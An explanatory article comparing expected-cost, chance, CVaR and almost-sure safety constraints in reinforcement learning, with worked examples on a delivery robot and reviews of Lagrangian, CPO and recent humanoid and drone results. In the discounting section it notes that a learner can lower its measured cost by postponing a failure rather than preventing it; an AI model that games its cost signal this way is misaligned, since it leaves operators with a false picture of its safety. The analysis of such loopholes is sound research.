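# Hard, probabilistic and expected-cost safety constraints compared

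## The four kinds of safety constraint

A safety constraint is a limit that a machine must respect while it pursues some other goal. If an engineer can predict the machine's behaviour exactly, the limit either holds or fails. But most machines face uncertainty from weather, wear, other people and gaps in their model of the world, so the same plan turns out differently on different days. The designer therefore has to decide whether the limit applies to the average day, most days, the bad days or every day. Each choice leads to a different mathematical constraint, and a machine can meet one while badly breaking another.

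Two research fields work on the problem. Control theory designs controllers from a model of a physical system, while safe reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn reward within limits. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) reviews both and tries to give them a common vocabulary. They needed one because even within reinforcement learning, "different safe-RL papers solve different problems," according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

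### A delivery robot and its model

Suppose a wheeled robot delivers parcels along city pavements. Its state at each second consists of its position and speed, its battery charge, the weight of its parcel and the positions of people nearby. It then takes an action by choosing a speed and direction. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. An episode is one complete run from the depot to a customer's door, and the horizon is the maximum length of an episode, say 600 one-second steps.

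The designer gives each step a reward, which measures success, such as points for delivering a parcel on time, and a cost, which measures harm. Suppose the cost is 1 point for every second the robot spends within half a metre of a pedestrian, 100 points for scraping a parked car and 5,000 for hitting a person. The episode cost, C, is the total cost over one run. The budget, d, is the limit the operator sets, say 10 points.

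The episode cost C varies from run to run. The same policy on the same street may produce C = 0 on a quiet morning and C = 12 when the schools let out. So "C ≤ 10" is not yet a requirement we can check a policy against, because it constrains a single number and a policy has a distribution of episode costs.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) collects all these pieces into one model. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a list: the possible states, the possible actions, the horizon T, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function, the cost function c, the budget d, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. With s for states and a for actions, the episode cost is

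C = c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}),

and the task is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those that satisfy a constraint on C.

Some authors use the term "CMDP" more broadly than others. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat a CMDP as an ordinary decision process plus a constraint, and they describe seven formulations of that constraint. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, assume the constraint is a limit on the average cost unless they state otherwise. Papers that use "CMDP" without explanation usually mean this too.

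Many papers also discount the cost: they multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so that later harm counts for less. With γ = 0.99, hitting a person at second 500 would add about 33 points to the total instead of 5,000. Discounting makes little sense for a limit meant to prevent injuries, so C is the undiscounted sum.

### The four constraints

The expected-cost constraint is

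E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities. It limits that average and no single run, so cheap runs can pay for dear ones. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs gave this kind of constraint its standard theory. Routledge, its publisher, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and the book works through a queue with one server. People are mostly content to average quantities like these. For the safety of a building or the avoidance of bankruptcy, Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, found the approach "generally ridiculous", though he accepted averages for long-run operation, where ups and downs can safely cancel. An operator who pays for scraped paint across a large fleet is in that position. A pedestrian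 is not.

The chance constraint limits how often things go wrong:

P(C > d) ≤ ε.

With ε = 1%, no more than one run in a hundred may exceed the budget in the long run, but those runs may exceed it by any amount. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper proposed such constraints in 1959, in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, for planning over time under uncertainty. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) says the method permits violations "up to specified probability limits". Rockafellar objects that the probability alone does not distinguish an inconvenience from a disaster. The designer must also define what counts as a violation. Brunke and colleagues apply the probability to each time step separately, whereas the joint chance constraint that Wachi and colleagues describe covers a whole episode. Over 600 steps, an allowance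 of 1% per step is much looser than 1% per run.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. The constraint is

CVaR_α(C) ≤ d.

To estimate conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) for α = 10%, sort 1,000 runs by cost and average the 100 with the highest cost. The constraint therefore limits the average cost of the worst runs. At α = 100% it becomes the expected-cost constraint, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches a limit on the largest cost. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) introduced the term and a practical way to minimise CVaR, which it applied to investment portfolios. Finance papers usually state the level as 1 − α, so a "90% CVaR" averages the worst 10%.

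Last comes the almost-sure constraint,

P(C ≤ d) = 1.

An almost-sure constraint covers every episode except for a collection whose total probability is zero. Wachi and colleagues cite two 2022 papers by Sootla and colleagues as recent work on it. They also describe a per-step version, in which each step's cost must stay under a threshold with probability one. Torque limits on a robot arm are a natural use, because exceeding one even once can do irreversible damage, as Kushwaha and colleagues note. The drawback is that a compliant policy may not exist. Rockafellar gives the example of a structure that has to withstand storms, floods and earthquakes, where possibly no available design guarantees that it will stand.

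### What "hard" means

Engineers and machine-learning researchers both speak of hard constraints, and they do not always mean the almost-sure kind. In control theory the word often refers to a robust, or worst-case, constraint:

C ≤ d for every disturbance w in a stated set W.

A robust constraint requires a limit to hold under every disturbance the designer lists as possible, without assigning probabilities to them. Controllers commonly achieve this by keeping the system inside a robust invariant set, a set of states that it never leaves under any of those disturbances.

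A policy can satisfy either the robust or the almost-sure constraint while violating the other. Suppose the robot's designer proves that it stays within budget around any pedestrian who moves at up to two metres per second, so the robust constraint holds. If the robot hits a runner in one episode out of ten thousand, the almost-sure constraint fails, because the robot can meet runners even though W excludes them. Now suppose W includes the simultaneous failure of both brakes, to which the probability model assigns zero probability. A policy that would crash only in that case violates the robust constraint but satisfies the almost-sure one. The two meanings agree when W contains exactly the disturbances that the probability model can produce.

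Brunke and colleagues use both notions in one article. They state that a chance constraint with a required probability of one is identical to the hard constraint, and later describe robust controllers that respect limits for all possible bounded disturbances. Rockafellar's worst-case formulation likewise leaves out outcomes of probability zero, so it is almost-sure in effect, yet he says a strong attraction of the worst-case approach is that it largely avoids the need to specify probabilities.

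Other authors stretch the word further:

- *SB-TRPO* (2025) applies "hard" to a CMDP with a budget of zero. Costs are never negative, so they can average zero only if almost every episode costs nothing, and the average limit becomes an almost-sure one.
- In *Safe Score Matching* (2026), "hard" is a limit that must hold at every step, and "soft" is the usual CMDP limit on cumulative cost. The system in that paper has no randomness in its dynamics, so a fixed starting state and a non-random policy give a single possible run and the almost-sure and robust readings coincide.
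- *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves "hard" for systems that provably never leave a safe set, and counts as "soft" the methods that merely charge a price for violations.
- Kushwaha and colleagues call per-step limits hard, but they also write of CMDPs as treating costs as "hard constraints", where the limit in question is on an average.

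The label is thus a poor guide to what a paper guarantees, and the formula is the thing to check.

### Four policies under one budget

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot has four candidate policies. Policy A takes a crowded high street and spends nine seconds too close to people on every run. B cuts through a car park and scrapes a car in 5% of runs. C crosses a main road and hits a person in 0.1% of runs. D follows a quiet path, but a crowd holds the robot up for eleven seconds in 2% of runs. The budget is 10 throughout, the chance constraint allows a 1% probability of exceeding it, and CVaR averages the worst 10% of runs.

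| Policy | Episode cost | Average cost (limit 10) | Probability that C > 10 (limit 1%) | CVaR of worst 10% (limit 10) | C ≤ 10 with probability one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 always | 9, pass | 0%, pass | 9, pass | pass |
| B | 0, but 100 in 5% of runs | 5, pass | 5%, fail | 50, fail | fail |
| C | 0, but 5,000 in 0.1% of runs | 5, pass | 0.1%, pass | 50, fail | fail |
| D | 0, but 11 in 2% of runs | 0.22, pass | 2%, fail | 2.2, pass | fail |

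All four policies satisfy the expected-cost constraint, including the one that hits people. Policy A has the highest average cost, so ranking the policies by average cost would put it last, even though it is the only one that never exceeds the budget.

The chance constraint accepts C, since one collision in a thousand runs is well within the 1% allowance, and rejects D because it goes one point over budget slightly too often. The CVaR constraint accounts for the size of the overshoot, so it rejects C and accepts D. CVaR seems better suited to catastrophic harm here, but it does not distinguish B from C. In both policies, every costly run falls within the worst tenth and all other runs cost nothing, so the CVaR is ten times the average, whether the harm comes from frequent scrapes or rare collisions.

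The CVaR figures average the worst 10% of all runs, including any that cost nothing. In a thousand runs of policy D, about twenty cost 11 points, so the worst hundred are those twenty plus eighty of the runs that cost nothing, and their average is 220/100 = 2.2. Averaging only the runs with a positive cost would give 11, and the policy would wrongly fail the constraint. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn against this common misreading and explain that when many outcomes share the same cost, the calculation may have to include only some of them.

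The verdicts also depend on the parameters. Policy D would score 11 and fail if CVaR averaged the worst 1% of runs, and policy C would fail if the chance limit were 0.05%.

Brunke and colleagues rank hard constraints highest, probabilistic ones next, and expected-cost limits lowest, alongside penalties that only encourage safe behaviour. The expected-cost constraint is not always the most lenient, although it rejects no policy in the table. A fifth policy that cost 20,000 points in 0.1% of runs and nothing otherwise would pass the 1% chance constraint but fail the expected-cost one, because its average cost would be 20, above the budget of 10. Only the almost-sure constraint guarantees the other three at the same budget. If a run costs at most 10 with probability 1, then the average over all runs and the average over the worst runs are also at most 10, and the probability of a violation is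 zero.

### Boole's inequality

A violation often has several possible causes, and a designer may know how likely each one is without knowing how they are related. Boole's inequality covers this case. For any two events,

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B),

and the same holds for any number of events. Suppose the robot scrapes a car in 2% of runs and stops with a flat battery in the middle of a road in 1%. The probability that at least one of the two happens is then at most 3%. It is exactly 3% if they never happen in the same run, 2.98% if they are independent, and 2% if the battery only ever fails on runs that also include a scrape. The bound holds in every case, so nobody has to work out which one is true.

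Call a time step unsafe if the robot is too close to a person. By the inequality, the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. If the probability is at most 1 in 60,000 at each of 600 steps, the episode has at most a 1% chance of containing an unsafe step. Wachi and colleagues report that Ono and colleagues (2015) used this bound to replace a joint chance constraint, which is hard to handle directly, with a limit on an expected sum. The replacement is cautious, sometimes very cautious. If every unsafe episode has the robot stuck beside a pedestrian for ten steps, each one adds ten unsafe steps to the sum, so the bound is ten times the true probability.

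## Expected-cost limits and when they bound the probability of catastrophe

Most algorithms for safe reinforcement learning enforce the expected-cost constraint, E[C] ≤ d. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists 23 algorithms for this constraint and only four for the joint chance constraint.

The main reason is convenience. The episode cost is a sum over steps, and so is the total reward R, so the two fold into one sum. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot prices a point of cost at half a point of reward. Each second too close to a pedestrian then simply earns the robot half a point less. For any price λ,

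E[R] − λE[C] = E[(r₀ − λc₀) + (r₁ − λc₁) + …],

where r and c are the reward and cost at each step. Any algorithm that maximises reward can maximise this quantity without modification.

The probability of a violation during a run is harder to split into steps than a cumulative cost. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual algorithms need a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to improve some quantity. Researchers had no ready formula for the gradient of the probability of staying safe, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this is why the field settled on cumulative costs. Their group has since supplied a formula, which reduces the obstacle.

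### One update of a Lagrangian method

The Lagrange multiplier λ is hard to choose by hand. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tested fixed values of λ on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With λ = 1 the robot incurred very high costs, and with λ = 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

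Lagrangian methods avoid the guess by adjusting the price during training. One update goes like this:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their costs. Say the average is 14, against a budget of 10.
2. Change the policy's parameters a little, in the direction that raises the total of r − λc at the current price, say λ = 0.5.
3. Move the price to max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where Ĉ is the measured average cost and η is a small step size. With η = 0.05 the price rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

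If the next batch has an average cost of 8, the Lagrange multiplier falls back to 0.6. The multiplier stops changing when the average cost equals the limit, or when the multiplier reaches zero because the limit no longer restricts anything.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, proved that the constrained problem has no duality gap: the best reward under the limit equals the best value of the penalized (Lagrangian) problem with the right penalty weight. The proof needs bounded rewards and at least one policy that keeps expected cost strictly below the limit. A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly, which introduces a gap that grows in proportion to the representation error. Their convergence result also assumes that the policy-optimization step nearly finds the best policy for each penalty weight,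 which no practical algorithm guarantees.

Keeping to the limit is harder during training. In the circle task, Achiam and colleagues found that a robot trained with an adjustable multiplier on its cost roughly kept to its limit until around the 350th iteration. Then it learned to run, and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Nine years later, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised difficulty even with a single multiplier, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a feedback controller from control engineering to reduce the oscillations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy may violate its constraints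 while the multiplier is still adapting, and recommends separate safeguards for physical systems.

### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not carry a price over from one update to the next. It works out a new one each time by solving a small optimisation problem. Let Δ be the proposed change to the policy's parameters. From a batch of episodes the algorithm estimates g, the slope of the reward with respect to the parameters, and b, the slope of the cost. It then looks for the Δ that solves

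maximise gᵀΔ, subject to Ĉ + bᵀΔ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ρ.

The first condition requires the predicted cost after the step to stay within budget. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the slopes are only reliable nearby. H measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities shift as the parameters change, and ρ limits that shift. The algorithm then checks the proposed step against the sampled data and shortens it if the data do not support the estimated cost or reward. If no permitted step meets the budget, the algorithm takes the one that most reduces cost, regardless of reward.

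Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one update can overshoot the budget. The overshoot is at most

√(2ρ) · γA / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and A is the largest amount, over all states, by which one step of the new policy changes the expected future cost. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, that comes to about 1,400 times A. The theorem is therefore too loose to reassure anyone by itself, and the case for CPO rests mostly on experiments. In simulations with a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, CPO kept the average cost close to the limit, and in the simplest tasks it tracked the limit almost exactly. Newer work treats it as a reference point: *CSPO* (2026) describes it among the related algorithms, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on its update.

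Lagrangian methods and CPO both aim to limit the average cost, regardless of how costs vary across episodes. Chen and colleagues note that such a limit allows a violation in every run if the violations are small enough in total.

### From an average to a probability

An average can still bound the probability of catastrophe if the designer chooses the cost with that in mind. The cleanest case is a catastrophe that ends the episode and costs 1, while nothing else costs anything. The episode cost C is then either 0 or 1, so

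E[C] = 0 · P(no catastrophe) + 1 · P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe).

If a run costs 1 when it ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise, a limit of d = 0.01 on the average cost is exactly a 1% limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) proved this for systems with "error states", which terminate the run. Its motivating example was a chemical plant that might explode. Geibel and Wysotzki thought it inappropriate to subtract a penalty for an explosion from the plant's yield when lives are at stake. They also objected that a large penalty makes the controller avoid explosions but doesn't tell the operator how likely one is. So they kept the failure probability separate and set a threshold for it. Their algorithm gradually put more weight on performance until the probability of failure reached the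 threshold. They used it to control a tank feeding a distillation column, where the inflow was random and the liquid level and concentrations had to stay within set ranges.

A similar identity holds for systems that run indefinitely. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a system that enters a forbidden state never leaves it. The share of time spent in forbidden states then tends to 1 in a run that fails and stays at 0 in a run that never fails. The expected long-run share therefore equals the probability of ever failing.

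Often the harm does not end the run. A robot that comes too close to someone carries on, and the designer charges 1 for every unsafe step. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. By Boole's inequality,

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

If the expected number of unsafe steps per run is limited to 0.01, at most 1% of runs contain any unsafe step. A limit of 25 gives no useful bound on that percentage, because a policy can meet it while taking 25 unsafe steps on every run. Yet 25 is the customary limit in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers have used to test many of these algorithms.

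The average count also bounds the probability from below. A 600-step episode can contain at most 600 unsafe steps, so a policy that averages its full allowance of 25 per episode must be unsafe in at least 25/600 (4.2%) of episodes. The true figure could be anywhere from 4.2% to 100%.

Suppose the designer wants a joint chance constraint with ε = 1% over 600 steps. A policy with E[N] ≤ 0.01 satisfies it, and a policy with E[N] > 6 violates it. Between those values, E[N] alone doesn't determine whether a policy satisfies the constraint, because the failure probability also depends on how the unsafe steps cluster. In a thousand runs, twenty unsafe steps in a single run and one unsafe step in each of twenty runs both give E[N] = 0.02, but the failure probabilities are 0.1% and 2%.

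Setting the limit at ε is the safe choice, but it can be much stricter than the constraint it replaces. Paternain and colleagues show that some policy will meet this limit if there is one that stays safe throughout with probability 1 − ε/(T + 1), where T + 1 is the number of states in an episode, counting from 0 to T. For ε = 1% and 600 states, that means a policy that fails in one run out of 60,000. Such a policy is not necessary, since a brief violation uses up less of the allowance than a long one, but the example gives a rough idea of how much stricter the limit can be.

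Chen and colleagues bound the reward that the designer gives up by using the stricter limit. For long episodes the bound is about λε, where λ is the multiplier at the stricter limit. Their cost is the fraction of steps that are unsafe, so λ is the rate at which reward would rise as the permitted fraction increased. If safety requires giving up little reward in a task, λ is small and the surrogate loses little. But λ depends on ε and may rise as ε shrinks.

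Real cost signals usually mix small harms with large ones. Markov's inequality covers that case. For any cost that is never negative and any threshold x,

P(C ≥ x) ≤ E[C] / x.

The bound holds because runs that cost at least x contribute at least x · P(C ≥ x) to the average cost, and the other runs contribute at least zero. So if a catastrophe costs 1,000 and the average cost is limited to 25, a catastrophe can happen in at most 25/1,000, or 2.5%, of runs. A policy reaches that rate if its average cost is 25 and all of it comes from catastrophes. For the delivery robot, the limit is 10 and hitting a person costs 5,000, so the bound is 0.2%. The policy that hit a person in one run out of a thousand was at half that bound.

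The designer can make the bound on the probability of catastrophe as small as desired by assigning catastrophe a higher cost. With a limit of 25, a bound of one in a million requires a cost of 25 million. But the average cost then depends on an event so rare that a batch of a thousand training episodes will nearly always contain no catastrophe. The measured average will omit the cost the limit was meant to control, and the multiplier will not respond to it. If the variance of the cost is also known and small, Cantelli's inequality gives a tighter bound than Markov's.

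### Late failures under discounting

All three results assume that a catastrophe costs the same whenever it happens. Many algorithms, such as Achiam and colleagues' CPO, instead limit a discounted sum of costs, so a later catastrophe counts for less.

Suppose again that failure ends the run and costs 1, and let γ = 0.99. A policy that always fails at step 500 has an average discounted cost of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, and satisfies a limit of 0.01. So does any policy that always fails at step 459 or later. A designer who reads the limit as "at most a 1% chance of failure" is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Worse, discounting lets a learner lower its measured cost by postponing a failure instead of preventing it.

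Discounting by 0.99 per step is equivalent to giving the robot a 1% chance of switching itself off after each step, since the chance that it is still running at step t is then 0.99ᵗ, the same as the discount. Paternain and colleagues use this equivalence between a discounted sum and a run of random length. A discounted limit of 0.01 therefore bounds the probability that the robot fails before a random shutdown, which comes after about 100 steps on average. That bound is nearly irrelevant for a robot that has to last 600 steps.

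The designer can restore the guarantee by tightening the limit. If the expected discounted count of unsafe steps is at most εγᵀ, then the probability of any violation up to step T is at most ε, because every step up to T has a weight of at least γᵀ. For ε = 1% and T = 500, the limit has to fall from 0.01 to about 0.000066. Paternain and colleagues prove a result of this kind for tasks with no fixed end, but it doesn't limit failures after the chosen time. Their sufficient condition for a solution to exist is also strict. With these numbers, it requires a policy that fails in no more than about one run in 1.5 million.

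The other fix is to raise the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.999, a failure that is certain to occur at step 500 has a discounted cost of 0.61, far above a limit of 0.01.

### A humanoid and a drone

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), a Caltech group, apply these ideas to real robots. They assign a cost of 1 − ε/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −ε/(T + 1) to each safe one, and require the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, the ε/(T + 1) terms sum to ε over the episode, so the total cost is N − ε. The constraint is therefore E[N] ≤ ε, the strict limit on the count of unsafe steps, and the chance constraint holds exactly.

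They do discount, though, because they found that training worked better that way. They prove that the probability of a violation is then at most ε plus an error term no larger than

εT(1 − γ) / (2γᵀ).

For a fixed episode length T, the error is of order εT(1 − γ) and vanishes as γ approaches 1. With ε = 10%, T = 500 steps and γ = 0.9999, the guarantee is about 10.3%, slightly worse than the 10% target.

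The experiments used γ = 0.99. The humanoid's episodes lasted 500 steps (ten seconds at 50 decisions per second), with ε = 10%. Putting those values into the exact form of the bound gives a "probability" of about 3. For the drone, at 100 decisions per second with ε = 5%, it is more than 100. So the theorem gives no guarantee at these settings. A tighter proof alone would not fix this, because under the basic costs, a humanoid that fell in the last two steps of every run would satisfy the discounted constraint. Mestres and colleagues give an exact correction, which shrinks the allowance ε/(T + 1), but for the humanoid it would have to shrink about thirtyfold. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that the experiments did not meet some of the theory's other assumptions, such as the number of sampled episodes per update.

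Their algorithm starts from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for maximising reward. At each update it takes the ordinary PPO step if that step satisfies an estimated safety condition, and otherwise takes the closest step that does. They first tried giving each run a single cost, 1 if it contained any violation and 0 if not, which matches the chance constraint directly. Learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse. The per-step version also gives less credit to safe states near the edge of the safe region, which teaches the robot to stay away from the edge.

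In simulation the method did well:

- A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk with far fewer violations than plain PPO and a comparable final reward. The safe region required it to keep its body above 0.67 metres and roughly upright.
- On a squatting task, where the body had to stay above 0.4 metres, the method beat CPO on both safety and reward. It was safer than PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a learned price to PPO, and earned very similar reward.
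- Plain PPO with a fixed safety penalty matched it on the same task, but only with a well-chosen penalty, and the right value varied a lot from task to task.

The low violation rates may be partly due to how the training code estimates the constraint. It uses short stretches of 24 or 32 steps, which over training come from all parts of the episode, so a late fall counts about as much as an early one. That would remove much of the problem that discounting causes in the theorem, though Mestres and colleagues do not make this argument.

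The group then ran the trained policies on the physical robots without further training. The humanoid performed its whole-body motions, and a small Crazyflie drone flew to changing targets, dodged approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These were demonstrations with no count of trials or failures, and a few successful flights are not enough to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 1% one.

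## Averaging over random choices, starting states and histories

An expected-cost constraint averages over randomness in the environment, such as pedestrians who step out without warning. It also averages over the policy's own random choices, the states in which episodes start, and the different ways an episode can unfold before a given moment. Some training guarantees even average over the successive policies an algorithm produces before its final one.

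### Taking a risk in a quarter of episodes

Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between a risky action, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 100, and a safe action, with no reward and no cost. Its average cost must not exceed 25. If it takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward is 10p and its average cost is 100p, so p can be at most 0.25. The best policy therefore takes the risky action in a quarter of episodes and earns an average reward of 2.5.

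A quarter of the episodes have a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of zero, so the average meets the budget of 25 even though some episodes exceed it fourfold. The environment is deterministic here, so the average is taken only over the agent's random choices. Without randomising, the agent could meet the budget only by playing safe every time and earning nothing. A joint chance constraint can also favour a mixture of policies, but an almost-sure constraint gives no reason to randomise, because every action the policy might draw has to keep within the limit by itself.

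The example also shows a difficulty with Lagrangian methods, because no multiplier λ makes p = 0.25 the only best choice. At λ = 0.1 the risky action is worth 10 − 0.1 · 100 = 0, the same as the safe one, so the agent is indifferent. With a smaller λ it should always take the risky action, and with a larger λ it should never take it.

This is consistent with the result of Paternain and colleagues that the penalised problem has the same best value as the constrained one. At λ = 0.1, every policy scores 10p − 0.1(100p − 25) = 2.5, which is the best reward under the limit. But the policy that takes the risk in every episode also scores 2.5, even though it exceeds the limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) therefore calls it "seriously flawed" to suppose that someone who knew the right λ could just solve the penalised problem.

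### The linear program over state-action frequencies

For larger problems, a linear program finds the best policy. Such a program maximises a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Here the variables are state-action frequencies, also called occupancy measures: q_t(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. Average reward and average cost are then both weighted sums,

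E[R] = Σ q_t(s, a) r(s, a) and E[C] = Σ q_t(s, a) c(s, a),

over all steps, states and actions. The program maximises E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d and to conditions that keep the frequencies possible. At step 0, the frequencies in each state must add up to the probability of starting there. After that, the chance of being in a state must equal the chance of arriving in it:

Σ_a q_{t+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} q_t(s, a) P(s′ | s, a).

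The solution gives the policy directly. In state s at step t, the agent takes action a with probability q_t(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s at that step. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* develops this approach at length. The ordinary planning method works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) points out that the equations behind this method fail once there is a constraint, so it can't be used here.

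The number of constraints in the linear program limits how much randomness the best policy needs. A linear program that has a solution has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints. Each state that the agent can reach at a given step adds one flow equation and needs at least one non-zero frequency, for the action taken there. With K limits on average costs, there can therefore be at most K extra non-zero frequencies. So with one budget, the best policy needs to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state at one step.

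Similar bounds hold for systems that run indefinitely. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proved that under K limits on long-run average cost, it is never necessary to randomise in more than K states, provided every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. For discounted costs, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proved that K extra actions are enough. It also notes that a policy that randomises in only one state may return to that state repeatedly and randomise each time, and it constructs an alternative that stops randomising after some step.

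### One draw per step or one draw per episode

An agent can randomize once, by drawing a deterministic policy at the start and following it to the end, rather than at each step. In *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023) showed that for undiscounted, non-negative costs and K limits, a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is optimal under mild conditions. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that in a sensor-scheduling problem, limits that don't bind at the optimum, or that duplicate others, need no extra policy.

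The expected-cost constraint treats the two kinds of randomisation as equivalent, but they spread the harm very differently. Let the choice between risky and safe come up four times in an episode, and raise the budget to 100. Three policies all have an average reward of 10 and an average cost of 100:

| Policy | Episodes that cost more than 100 | CVaR of worst 25% | Chance of the maximum cost, 400 |
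| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the risk with probability 0.25 at each step | 26% | 222 | 0.4% |
| Draw once: always risky with probability 0.25, otherwise always safe | 25% | 400 | 25% |
| Take the risk at the first step only | 0% | 100 | 0% |

The constraint does not favour the last policy, even though it involves no randomness and never exceeds the budget. The policy works because the agent can spread its allowance over time, which it could not do when there was only one choice to make. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* found that a similar round-robin policy, which does not randomise, is optimal for a system that runs indefinitely under one constraint. A designer who wants predictable episodes may therefore get them without losing average reward, but must specify that requirement separately.

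### The average of the training policies and the last one

In the one-choice example, Lagrangian training can produce a mixture of risky and safe behaviour that no designer chose. Suppose the step size is 0.001 and the agent fully adapts to each value of the multiplier λ. At λ = 0.09 the agent always takes the risk, so the average cost is 100 and λ rises by 0.001 · 75 to 0.165. The agent then always plays safe, and λ falls by 0.025 per update, to 0.14, then 0.115, then 0.09, where the cycle repeats.

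One policy in every four is always risky and the other three are always safe. Their average cost is 25 and their average reward is 2.5, so the average over training is optimal. But if training stops at a risky policy, the operator deploys one that has a cost of 100 in every episode. Practical algorithms change the policy gradually, which reduces the swings but may not remove them. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows a standard method oscillating on a problem of this kind, with one state and two actions.

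Most guarantees for these methods apply to the mixture policy, which draws one of the policies produced during training at random. Lu and colleagues object that the operator has to store every policy, and that the limit holds only on average over the draw. Practitioners normally deploy the final policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

The same averaging hides harm done during training. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, compare two ways of adding up violations over the successive policies. With C_k for the episode cost under the k-th policy, they are

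Σ_k (E[C_k] − d) and Σ_k max(0, E[C_k] − d).

In the signed sum, a policy that is safer than necessary offsets an unsafe one, which researchers call error cancellation. The sum of positive parts does not allow this. Over 1,000 updates of the cycle above, the signed sum is 0 and the sum of positive parts is 18,750. Müller and colleagues object to error cancellation because, if a car crashes into a wall, driving very cautiously in the next episode does not undo the crash.

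Researchers still use the signed sum. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, prove that under their algorithm it grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors. Cancellation seems fine for limiting the average delay of a wireless transmitter, one of the uses they mention, but the signed sum is a poor measure for a robot that learns among people.

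#### How a smoother policy stops the oscillation

The usual repair is to pay the agent a small bonus for acting unpredictably, measured by the entropy of its policy. With a bonus of weight τ, the best probability of taking the risk in the example becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^{−(10 − 100λ)/τ}).

For τ = 1, p falls smoothly as λ rises, from 0.73 at λ = 0.09 to 0.5 at 0.1 and 0.12 at 0.12, instead of jumping from 1 to 0. At λ ≈ 0.111, the only optimal choice is p = 0.25. With a step size of 0.0005, updates starting from λ = 0.09 settle there after about four rounds.

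Müller and colleagues combine the entropy bonus with a term that pulls the Lagrange multiplier towards zero. Both terms shift the solution slightly, so the proof depends on choosing their weight carefully. Müller and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first of its type whose sum of positive violations grows more slowly than the number of episodes when the agent starts without a model of the environment. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) had earlier proved convergence of the final policy for a known environment with a single constraint.

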